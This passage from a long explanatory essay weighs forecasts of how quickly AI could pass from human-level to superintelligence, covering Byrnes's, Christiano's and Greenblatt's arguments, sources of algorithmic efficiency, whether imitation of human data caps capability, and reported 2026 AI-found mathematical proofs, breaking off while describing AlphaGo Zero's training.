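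Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Our DNA holds less than 800 megabytes of information, far too little to list the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections, so it must specify something much more compact that builds and trains them. Byrnes thinks the essential part is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that repeats a similar unit about 100 million times. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and us, yet humans used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which it had evolved for.

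Byrnes therefore expects that once the new kind of AI is doing anything impressive, turning it into a superintelligence will take only about 0 to 30 person-years of further research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*. This would take at most two calendar years, and possibly no time at all, because a single training run might pass both milestones. He guesses that the training could run on something like one gaming graphics card and would use a thousandth of the computation that went into the largest language models of 2022. The 30 person-years don't include the work of discovering the new method and making it useful, which he expects to be long and hard.

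Byrnes argues that the last stretch would be short because he thinks most of the difficulty lies in reaching a skilled human's level. Whatever gets a system that far will, in his view, take it further with more training and a trivial amount of extra research. Language models acquired useful abilities early by imitating human text, but a system that doesn't imitate has to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it taught itself Go, chess and shogi by self-play. Byrnes gives a human example of learning without imitation. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had not grown up with a grammatical language created one, whereas a language model trained on text without grammar would not invent any.

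Byrnes also challenges people who expect gradual progress to name an obstacle that would let the new systems do impressive things but keep them below superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of work. He rules out a lack of neurons, speed or copies, because these are easy to add, and he can't think of anything else that would fit.

Byrnes's forecast doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky has put much more weight on that process. Byrnes expects that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will also be excellent at everything else. It could certainly improve itself further, he says, but that would hardly matter because the important change would already have happened. He compares the result to a million sped-up copies of John von Neumann who can share their thoughts.

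### Hanson, Christiano and the case for small steps

In 2008, on the blog they then shared, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether AI would advance in large or small steps. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could take one small project from obscurity to dominance. Hanson replied that innovations in most fields are numerous and small, and that they spread among competitors, who buy, copy and build on one another's work. He also thought that a mind's usefulness comes mostly from the many particular things it knows, and he praised Cyc for that reason.

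Language models partly support both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. They depend on an enormous store of knowledge, as Hanson expected, but they acquire it through a fairly simple learning procedure, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. Many large companies build them, and their models are often only months apart, which looks much more like the world Hanson expected than like a breakthrough by one small team.

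In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave another argument for gradual progress: before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, because many people are trying and the slightly worse one would already be worth a lot of money. To make this measurable, he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He responded to the example of chimpanzees and humans by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, so it could leave a large and easy improvement unmade for a long time. Companies competing to build useful AI, by contrast, have a strong incentive to find such improvements early.

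In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on, and chose whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave it 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025. The date favoured Yudkowsky, but progress looked more like the gradual kind Christiano expected, because a DeepMind system had missed gold by one point the year before.

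Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1* that Christiano's argument applies to Byrnes's new kind of AI as well. He expects the first versions of any new method to be inefficient. He also expects someone to run one on a huge cluster of computers, perhaps combined with a language model, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. That early system would automate large parts of AI research. Greenblatt adds that language models have a simple core too. A 30-page guide could explain much of how they work, but developing them took many years of research.

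Challenged to name an obstacle, Greenblatt points to the inefficiency of early systems. To match the best experts, a new system might at first need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime. It would still be impressive, but making it as efficient as a brain would take time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that would take a little over six years.

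Greenblatt also reads the evidence from AlphaZero differently. From its training record, he estimates that each tenfold increase in computation raised a Go program by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human players. At that rate, a program would need roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from two standard deviations above the median, the level of a skilled player, to about 7.5, far beyond the world champion. That would take 18 months to two and a half years if effective compute grew tenfold a year. For general AI near the level of top experts, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same gain would take more than four and a half years.

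Evolution is another reason to expect useful partial versions. Natural selection can't plan ahead, so each step that led to the human brain must have been useful, or at least harmless, at the time. But engineers who copy a finished design may not follow the same order. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece could have nothing that works until the last valve is in place, even though all the earlier engines it was developed from worked.

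The case for small steps is better supported for the next few years, because today's commercially important systems are improving in public and in many places at once. It is weaker against a method that nobody uses yet. But Byrnes concedes that extremely profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for long after they become possible. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a better-shaped baseball bat, most of which are much easier to overlook than a machine that can do everyone's job.

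### The Riemann comparison

Byrnes argued in 2025 that a simple core of intelligence might stay hidden for a long time, and compared it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that would give very precise estimates of how many prime numbers there are below any given size. No one had proved it, despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes argued that the proof need not be extraordinarily complicated, since many proofs look elegant afterwards but took great effort to find.

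The comparison can now be tested. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version that he had found with Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker found no errors.

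At that length, the proof looked like the opposite of a simple idea, but much of the length was evidently unnecessary. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version that also passed every check and had about 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of the original. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts a written version of the original at about 60,000 pages and reports that Alpöge admitted his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke.

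The shorter version came from a rewrite, because deleting code that the final theorems didn't use removed very little. Volunteers who tried this could cut at most about 8 per cent, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. They also found that the final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of the original proof. The rest builds the tools for it, including large areas of established mathematics that Lean's library lacked.

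The outline of the proof is now fairly simple. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sums it up as one hard estimate about prime numbers and two well-understood steps that derive the theorem from it. In early December, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that assumes the hard part of the estimate. Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long in late November, yet the estimate still depended on thirteen statements that the guide didn't prove, and readers have to go to the Lean code for those. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on the later stage when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". The Riemann hypothesis hasn't reached that stage, so it is too early to say how elegant the proof will look.

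Byrnes was right that a famous and valuable problem can stay open for generations and then be solved. But the solution drew on a great deal of mathematics that other people had developed in the meantime, and nobody could have written it in 1859. If the core of intelligence is like this, the last step may be short only because many earlier steps supplied the parts. That is compatible with Byrnes's 30 person-years, which exclude the earlier work, and with Hanson's picture of how innovation accumulates.

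A proof is also a poor model for a learning algorithm because the comparison assumes that success comes all at once. A proof with even a small gap doesn't establish the theorem, but a learning algorithm with a flaw usually still learns something, and its builders can sell it while they look for the flaw.

The way Alpöge found the proof fits poorly with another part of Byrnes's forecast. Byrnes expected language models to remain helpful research tools, in the same class as search engines and code editors, and not to become independent researchers. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the early work, but by his own account, which McBurnett quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which is more than any code editor has done. If a language model can supply the decisive ideas in number theory, it might also supply them in the theory of learning. Byrnes anticipated this possibility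 and thought it unlikely, but said that it might not matter much to him who discovers the new method, because he mainly worries about what happens afterwards.

### Where gains in efficiency came from

AI's progress so far is more direct evidence of the size of design steps. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year by multiplying three factors: about 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Better algorithms are the largest single factor, but spending and hardware together contribute more.

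A threefold yearly gain could come from one threefold improvement or from a dozen improvements of about 10 per cent each. Over ten years it compounds to a factor of about 59,000, which could also come from just two breakthroughs with a 243-fold gain each. The yearly average is the same in every case. Genewein and colleagues think the gains came largely from many small changes, with only a minor part from breakthroughs.

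Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reach a different conclusion about language models. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. In experiments on small models, they found that the key innovations of the period together accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

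They argue that most of the missing gain comes from innovations that help more as models grow. The most important is the Transformer, the network architecture behind today's language models, which replaced an older type called the LSTM. According to MIT FutureTech's summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, such innovations account for most of the efficiency gains of the past decade, while those that help equally at every scale account for less than 10 per cent.

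Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses an imaginary case to show how the usual method of measuring algorithmic progress can mislead. Suppose that a Transformer is more efficient than an LSTM at the scale of 2018, and that its advantage is ten times greater at the scale of 2025. If companies switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only bought more chips, the method would still show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, although nobody had improved an algorithm.

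Byrnes concludes that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably made training less than ten times more efficient, not counting the Transformer and the right settings for it. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better training data and to engineering that fits the software to particular chips. The gains from that engineering are limited, because software can't use more than 100 per cent of a chip's capacity. Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained a large language model, and his figures are rough estimates.

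Byrnes checks them against nanochat, a small language model that matches 2019's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. These multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit, so the match shows only that his account is possible.

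Part of the disagreement is about what counts as software progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes better data and calls the common name, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer. A reader replying to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objects that Byrnes should also count reinforcement learning and other training that comes after text prediction. With such training, a small model can match a much larger one that has only learned to predict text. This omission is serious when judging how large design steps can be, because reinforcement learning with automatic checks brought advanced mathematics within reach of models that had been far from it.

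The rate also depends on whether we look at the first system to reach some ability or at later ones that catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, examines how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls. One analysis gave a 60-fold reduction per year and another gave 16-fold. The forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200. A reader on LessWrong objected that a few unusually wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, produced the high figures. A model that wasted computation is easy to match with less, so part of the apparent progress may come from removing that waste.

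### A large idea without a sudden jump

The Transformer, introduced in 2017, shows that one idea can matter more than all the small improvements that followed it. Its benefits arrived gradually over many years, however, because its advantage over older networks grew as companies built larger computers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds a similar pattern in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose most valuable innovations work best at large scale. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, against 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the slightly older Llama 3.1-405B.

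This finding supports Hanson and Christiano more strongly than the count of innovations alone does. Even if progress depends on a few large ideas, it will look gradual from outside whenever those ideas produce large gains only at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also treats the finding as weak evidence against assuming that algorithmic progress will continue at past rates. If much of the measured progress came from growth in computing power, it may slow when that growth does.

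Byrnes draws the opposite lesson about sudden progress. If few large improvements followed the Transformer, then researchers get close to the best version of a method soon after they discover it. He loosely associates this view with Christiano, but takes it to mean that a new and much better method would also reach its full strength quickly. He calls the history of language models weak evidence, and thinks his case is stronger than that history suggests because the method he expects would need neither vast amounts of data nor much computation. Researchers could then test a new version in days, without waiting for anyone to build a data centre.

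The dispute depends more on that assumption about computation than on whether the core of intelligence is simple. If the first working version of the new method needs a large cluster, as Greenblatt expects, companies will first see a mediocre and expensive system and have a year or more to improve it. If it runs on a gaming card, hardly anyone may notice it before it is superhuman. Byrnes bases his low figure on his own estimate of what the brain computes, and nobody has built a system that could confirm it.

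## Whether learning from human data stops at the human level

In its first stage of training, a language model is trained almost entirely on text written by people. A system that learns to imitate this text might become no more capable than the people who wrote it, but Chalmers's argument requires the method to keep producing improvements beyond the human level. Researchers call this supposed limit the imitation ceiling.

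The best-known statement of the view that learning from human data stops at the human level is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led work on AlphaZero at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think that on its own it probably can't produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields. One reason is that the supply of text good enough to improve a strong system is running out. The other is that human data doesn't contain theorems that nobody has proved or technologies that nobody has invented.

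Silver and Sutton describe another ceiling, set by human judges. Developers often have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. The judges choose before anyone has acted on the answers, so they give a low mark to a strategy that is better than it looks, and the model learns to avoid it.

Silver and Sutton propose letting systems learn from the consequences of their own actions. For example, developers would ask someone who had eaten a cake to judge its recipe, rather than an expert who had only read it. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep. Silver and Sutton also want these systems to learn over months or years and to find ways of reasoning that don't copy human thought. They point out that a system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events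 by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People moved on from each way of thinking by testing their ideas against the world.

Such tests can be expensive. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a discussion between Silver and two particle physicists. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting a system learn by trial and error to steer the protons in the Large Hadron Collider, where a single mistake could melt the beam pipe. Kyle Cranmer said the method works well when experiments are fast and almost free, as in Go, but that even a harmless physical experiment takes time and money. Silver agreed that the method suits areas where a system can learn from small mistakes.

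How much a system needs to learn on its own depends on how capable it can become by learning from human data. A system could outperform every author in its training data without having any ideas new to humanity. It could do so by cancelling out the authors' mistakes, combining what they separately know, learning more than they needed to know to write the text, or making many attempts and choosing the best one.

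### Cancelling individual mistakes

Suppose 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. On average about 61 of them give the right answer, with a standard deviation of about five. A majority is 51 votes, which is about two standard deviations below that average, so the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

If the judges all share the same errors, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, the same as each judge. In real groups, errors are usually partly shared. If the errors of any two judges had a correlation of 0.1, the majority would be right roughly three quarters of the time. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each judge were right only 40 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right about 2 per cent of the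 time.

A single model can simulate a similar vote. For each next word or game move, it calculates probabilities that roughly match how often people chose each option. In a chess position, for example, 40 per cent of players might find the best move while the rest split evenly between six bad ones. A program that picks moves in those proportions would find the best one 40 per cent of the time, no more often than the players do.

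Operators can change this with a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the probability of the best move in the example rises from 40 to 73 per cent, and at 0.1 to above 99.99 per cent. Near zero, the program almost always plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted.

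### A chess model that beat its teachers

In an early demonstration, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three small networks to predict the next character in the written record of a chess game. The games came from the site Lichess, which recorded about a billion games in the first ten months of 2023. The researchers trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. They gave the networks no rules, no picture of the board, no player ratings and no reward for winning. They then had each network play 300 games against the program Stockfish at three levels of strength. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

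At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player with a 500-point lead is expected to score about 95 points in 100 games, so the first network would easily beat the best players it learned from. The advantage disappeared at higher temperatures. Zhang and colleagues proved that this must happen in their simplified setting, because a perfect copy of a mixed group is only as good as the group's average, which can't be higher than its best member.

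The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the mistakes in those games were too similar. A player rated 1000 may be like a player rated 1500 who makes random blunders, whereas players rated 1500 share weaknesses. In common positions, the stronger players' moves were less varied. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the players in the three sets of games also differed in skill.

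Lowering the temperature helped most in a small number of positions. It raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 per cent. One would expect this if the vote mainly removed occasional blunders.

The experiment refutes the simplest version of the imitation ceiling, which holds that a model can never outperform the best of the people it imitates. It gives much less reason to expect a system better than all people, since 1500 is an ordinary amateur's rating. If the explanation from shared mistakes is right, voting would help least at the top, because the few players strong enough to learn from have studied the same games and openings. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human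 experts could not.

### Combining what different people know

Several of the same researchers later studied other ways a model can outperform its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of people and places, so that no model could already know the facts about it. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained small language models on those paragraphs.

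In one experiment, each expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts, but a model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. The experts' errors were spread across many possible wrong answers, so the right answer was still the most common. This would be impossible with yes-or-no questions, because most of the experts would give the same wrong answer.

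Voting fails when most people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if people write mainly about what they know. For example, a lawyer might be right about 90 per cent of legal questions and 30 per cent of medical ones, and a doctor the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each is right 60 per cent of the time. If each writes 80 per cent of the text about their own field, a model that gives each answer as often as it appears in the text is right 78 per cent of the time, even without a vote. If both write equally about everything, the model is right 60 per cent of the time, and if each writes 80 per cent of the text about the other's field, 42 per cent.

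Abreu and colleagues derive the general condition for two experts. The one more likely to be right about a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it. In their experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1 per cent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects. This probably explains much of the breadth of today's language models. They can discuss cryptography and Dostoevsky equally well because different people wrote the texts on each.

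Combining facts into an answer that none of the experts had is harder. Suppose one expert knows which town an inventor was born in, and another knows which river runs through that town. Neither can name the river in the inventor's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with about a billion weights on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. On questions that needed two experts, the model was right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote down the intermediate fact first, its accuracy rose above 60 per cent.

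People have made discoveries by combining facts in this way. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two sets rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support. A model that has read most of the medical literature could look for millions of such connections, although someone would still have to find out which are true. Abreu and colleagues leave open whether a model can also discover a skill that no expert has even in part.

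### Predicting more than the writer knew

Writing a text can be much easier than predicting it. In an example Yudkowsky gave in 2023, someone publishes a list of numbers with their prime factors. They can choose two primes, such as 89 and 97, and multiply them to get 8,633. If the list puts the product first, a system that has to predict what comes next must factorise 8,633, which is harder than multiplying. Similarly, a scientist writing the results section of a paper only has to record what the instruments measured, but predicting those measurements would require knowing how that part of nature works.

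A perfect predictor would therefore have far more knowledge than the people whose text it predicts, so this kind of training doesn't inherently stop at the human level. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models were already better than people at predicting the next word.

Learning to predict human text may not produce a superhuman scientist, for two reasons. First, training favours whatever reduces the average error, and a model can achieve a low average without factorising large numbers or predicting the results of experiments. When a text gives a number followed by its two prime factors, each a hundred digits long, the model spreads its probability over the digits that might come next. Second, a model that knows more than the people whose writing it learned from will still write like them. A very good predictor of chess games expects a beginner to blunder,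 so if it continues a beginner's game it will blunder too. Its developers need a further method, such as a suitable prompt or reinforcement learning, to get it to use what it knows.

### Searching through many attempts

A vote selects the most common answer, so it discards a brilliant idea that occurs once in a thousand attempts. A search can keep that idea if something can recognise it. If the quality of a system's attempts follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the system's average. If the system is as good as a typical professional, its best attempt may be better than anything most professionals ever produce.

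However, the gains shrink quickly. The best of a million attempts is about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, only 1.7 more than the best of a thousand. Genewein and colleagues report a similar pattern in today's models, which improve with more computation on a problem but plateau fairly soon, and extra computation alone would not turn an AGI into an ASI.

A system can search far more efficiently if it can check its work along the way. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the system has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. If it can check only the finished proof, it will need about ten billion attempts at the whole proof on average. If it can check each step before moving on, it will need only about a hundred attempts at single steps. Real proofs are harder to find, because a proof checker can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads towards the theorem, and most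 valid steps don't.

A good search therefore depends on a sense of what is worth trying, which a language model gets largely from human text. Genewein and colleagues warn that such built-in assumptions make a search feasible but can also limit what it can find. If the assumptions rule out the right idea, or make it extremely unlikely, more computation won't help.

### The abstraction barrier

The DeepMind report takes this worry further with the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, one of its authors. Systems that train mainly on human writing receive concepts such as force and causality ready-made. They may be excellent at recombining these concepts but unable to form new ones of comparable importance. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't produce such concepts, because only an agent with experiences can connect symbols with physical reality in the first place.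 If he is right, the intelligence of any single system might stop at about the level of AGI, and any superhuman ability would come from its speed and memory.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with scientific knowledge that stops before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. They therefore suggest that the rapid rise in test scores may reflect mastery of what people already know and can check, and that models may not go beyond human reasoning as quickly as they have approached it.

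The thought experiment is less damaging than it seems, because any scientist from 1680, locked alone in a library, would fail it too. General relativity came 228 years after Newton's *Principia*, and in that time thousands of people developed new mathematics, built better instruments and wrote down their results for others to use. A fairer test would let many copies of the model work for a long time, keep notes and order experiments. Genewein and colleagues accept a version of this argument, since they think large groups of AI systems might become superhuman even if no individual system could pass the barrier.

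Lerchner's argument also depends on a disputed claim about experience. Mathematicians have introduced many new concepts, such as infinite sets of different sizes, without new observations of the physical world. Perhaps they could introduce them only because they had bodies and senses, but that would need a separate argument. The barrier is more plausible in the natural sciences, where researchers have to test new concepts in slow physical experiments.

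### Einstein's problem with the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more precise test, in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis regards this "Einstein Test" as a way to recognise AGI, which he defines as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. The test sets a very high standard for a definition of AGI based on the median person, since Einstein is the only person known to have met it.

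Choosing 1911 makes the test much easier than the pre-Newtonian version. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. He had also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight, though by only half the correct amount. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces and how to calculate with it. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was shifting by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain. The remaining step was to connect these results and see that gravity could be the curvature of space and time. Einstein still took four more years and needed a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann, to point him to the right geometry.

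A system that passed would have made one of the greatest conceptual steps in physics. A sceptic could still call it recombination, because the system would have worked from material already in print. But by that standard Einstein was also recombining, and the abstraction barrier would rule out very little of what scientists do.

Failure would also be hard to interpret. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers the possibility that AI hasn't found the next general relativity because no simple, testable theories remain. It proposes testing systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws, as well as giving them historical tests like Hassabis's. If they succeeded in both but made no comparable advance in real physics, the remaining theories might be too complex or too hard to test.

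### Models trained only on old texts

Researchers have begun to build the models that such historical tests require. The largest as of April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They cite Hassabis's question as an inspiration, but talkie can't be used to answer it, because the model's training text ends 15 years after general relativity was developed. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines or the 1942 patent for photocopying.

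So far they have run a simpler test of whether a model that has never read about digital computers can learn to program one. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples in the programming language Python, then gave them 100 tries at each of a set of short exercises. The models solved far fewer than models trained on the web, though results improved slowly with scale. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The change was tiny, but the model had to grasp that decoding reverses encoding.

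Another model, from *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), has a training cutoff closer to Hassabis's date. It has 7.24 billion weights and assigns lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913 than to descriptions of earlier ones. This is a good sign that its training data stops in 1913, but it doesn't show whether the model can discover anything. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* mentions another project, Machina Mirabilis, as a recent attempt at the 1911 test.

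These models are too small for their failures to count for much. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, talkie's training took about 2 × 10^22 operations, a fifty-thousandth of the 10^27 in the earlier example of how many copies a training cluster could run. No one would expect a model of talkie's size to revolutionise physics even if it had been trained on the whole modern web. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but Meta's Llama 3.1 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Scanned books also contain many transcription errors. A model learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from text produced by ordinary scanning software as from text that people had typed out, although simple corrections raised this to about 70 per cent.

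A success would be suspicious for the opposite reason, because modern knowledge can easily leak into the model or the test. Despite filtering, talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, probably from modern introductions and misdated documents. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to help train it for conversation. In a test of general relativity, even the wording of the question could give away the answer, because the examiner knows which of thousands of puzzles from 1911 turned out to matter.

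### The mathematics of October and November 2026

Unsolved mathematics problems avoid the problem of leaks, because nobody has a solution to leak. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. The Xena Project (2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts included code that lets a computer check the proof.

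Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two major results on the limits of computation appeared in November. The first concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of products, about 2.4 × 10^18 for a table with 20 rows. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. Since the late 1970s, theorists had suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a conjecture written as VP ≠ VNP. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that it has none. AI systems wrote both proofs, and Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both come in versions for Lean. The complexity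 theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called the result the year's most important in his field so far.

The other result settles how fast a computer can multiply two very large tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about *n*^3 operations for tables with *n* rows and columns, and decades of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the true limit to be 2. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which other researchers have since proved in their own way. On 24 November it added an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying tables with 10,000 rows and columns takes a trillion operations with an exponent of 3, about three billion with 2.37 and one billion with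 2.25.

These results rule out an imitation ceiling at the level of individual experts, at least for complete systems in mathematics. They also go beyond what a vote among experts could achieve. Before November, a model that cancelled out the experts' errors would have given 2 as the most likely exponent, because that was the common expectation. To reach 9/4, a system had to correctly disagree with most of the people it had learned from. Combining existing techniques may well have been enough, but specialists had missed some of those combinations for decades.

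### New answers and new concepts

In all of these cases the systems found new answers to questions that people had asked. Valiant had defined VP and VNP in 1979, and researchers had been competing to lower the exponent of matrix multiplication since 1969. People had already judged these problems important, stated them exactly and made it possible for a computer to recognise a solution. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concludes that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to make sense of the results. The claim about initial strategies seems too strong for OpenAI's batch of manuscripts, because a single prompt leaves little room for a strategy.

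Solving an old problem can still require a new concept. Around 1830, Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group to determine which polynomial equations can be solved using only arithmetic and roots. Groups became central to modern algebra and later to particle physics. The AI-written proofs may contain ideas of this kind, but it will take time to find out, because a definition that hundreds of lines of code depend on could be a convenient abbreviation or the beginning of a new field. The best evidence that it is more than an abbreviation would be mathematicians using it to solve problems it wasn't designed for.

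The proofs also don't test Lerchner's main claim, which is about forming concepts from observations of the physical world. AI-assisted proposals in physics appeared in the same ten days in November, including what VentureBeat describes as a candidate framework for quantising gravity. Lean can check whether such a theory's theorems follow from its assumptions, but only measurements can show whether it describes nature correctly. The proofs do show that a system can get well beyond existing human knowledge without forming new concepts from raw sensory data. This limits how much progress the barrier could prevent, because much of science and engineering consists of applying known concepts to hard problems.

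It is harder to say what the results imply about imitation itself, because the models did not learn only by predicting human text. Their developers also used reinforcement learning, which is close to the remedy that Silver and Sutton recommend. Human text gave the models the language of mathematics, its known theorems and a sense of which approaches are promising, and practice on problems with checkable answers may have supplied the rest of their ability. Researchers could separate the two contributions by testing a model as it was before reinforcement learning, with the same problems, proof checker and number of attempts as the finished system. If it solved nearly as many problems, prediction and search would be enough to surpass the best mathematicians. If it solved almost none, Silver and Sutton would be right that imitation needs something more, even though the ceiling they describe has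 not held back the systems that developers build.

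## Learning from self-generated trials

Silver and Sutton want systems to learn from the results of their own actions, a method that has already worked in board games. In 2017, Silver's team at DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. It was given the rules and started by playing random moves. Three days later, it was far stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol.

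### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain the method. A single neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. Training then repeats three steps:

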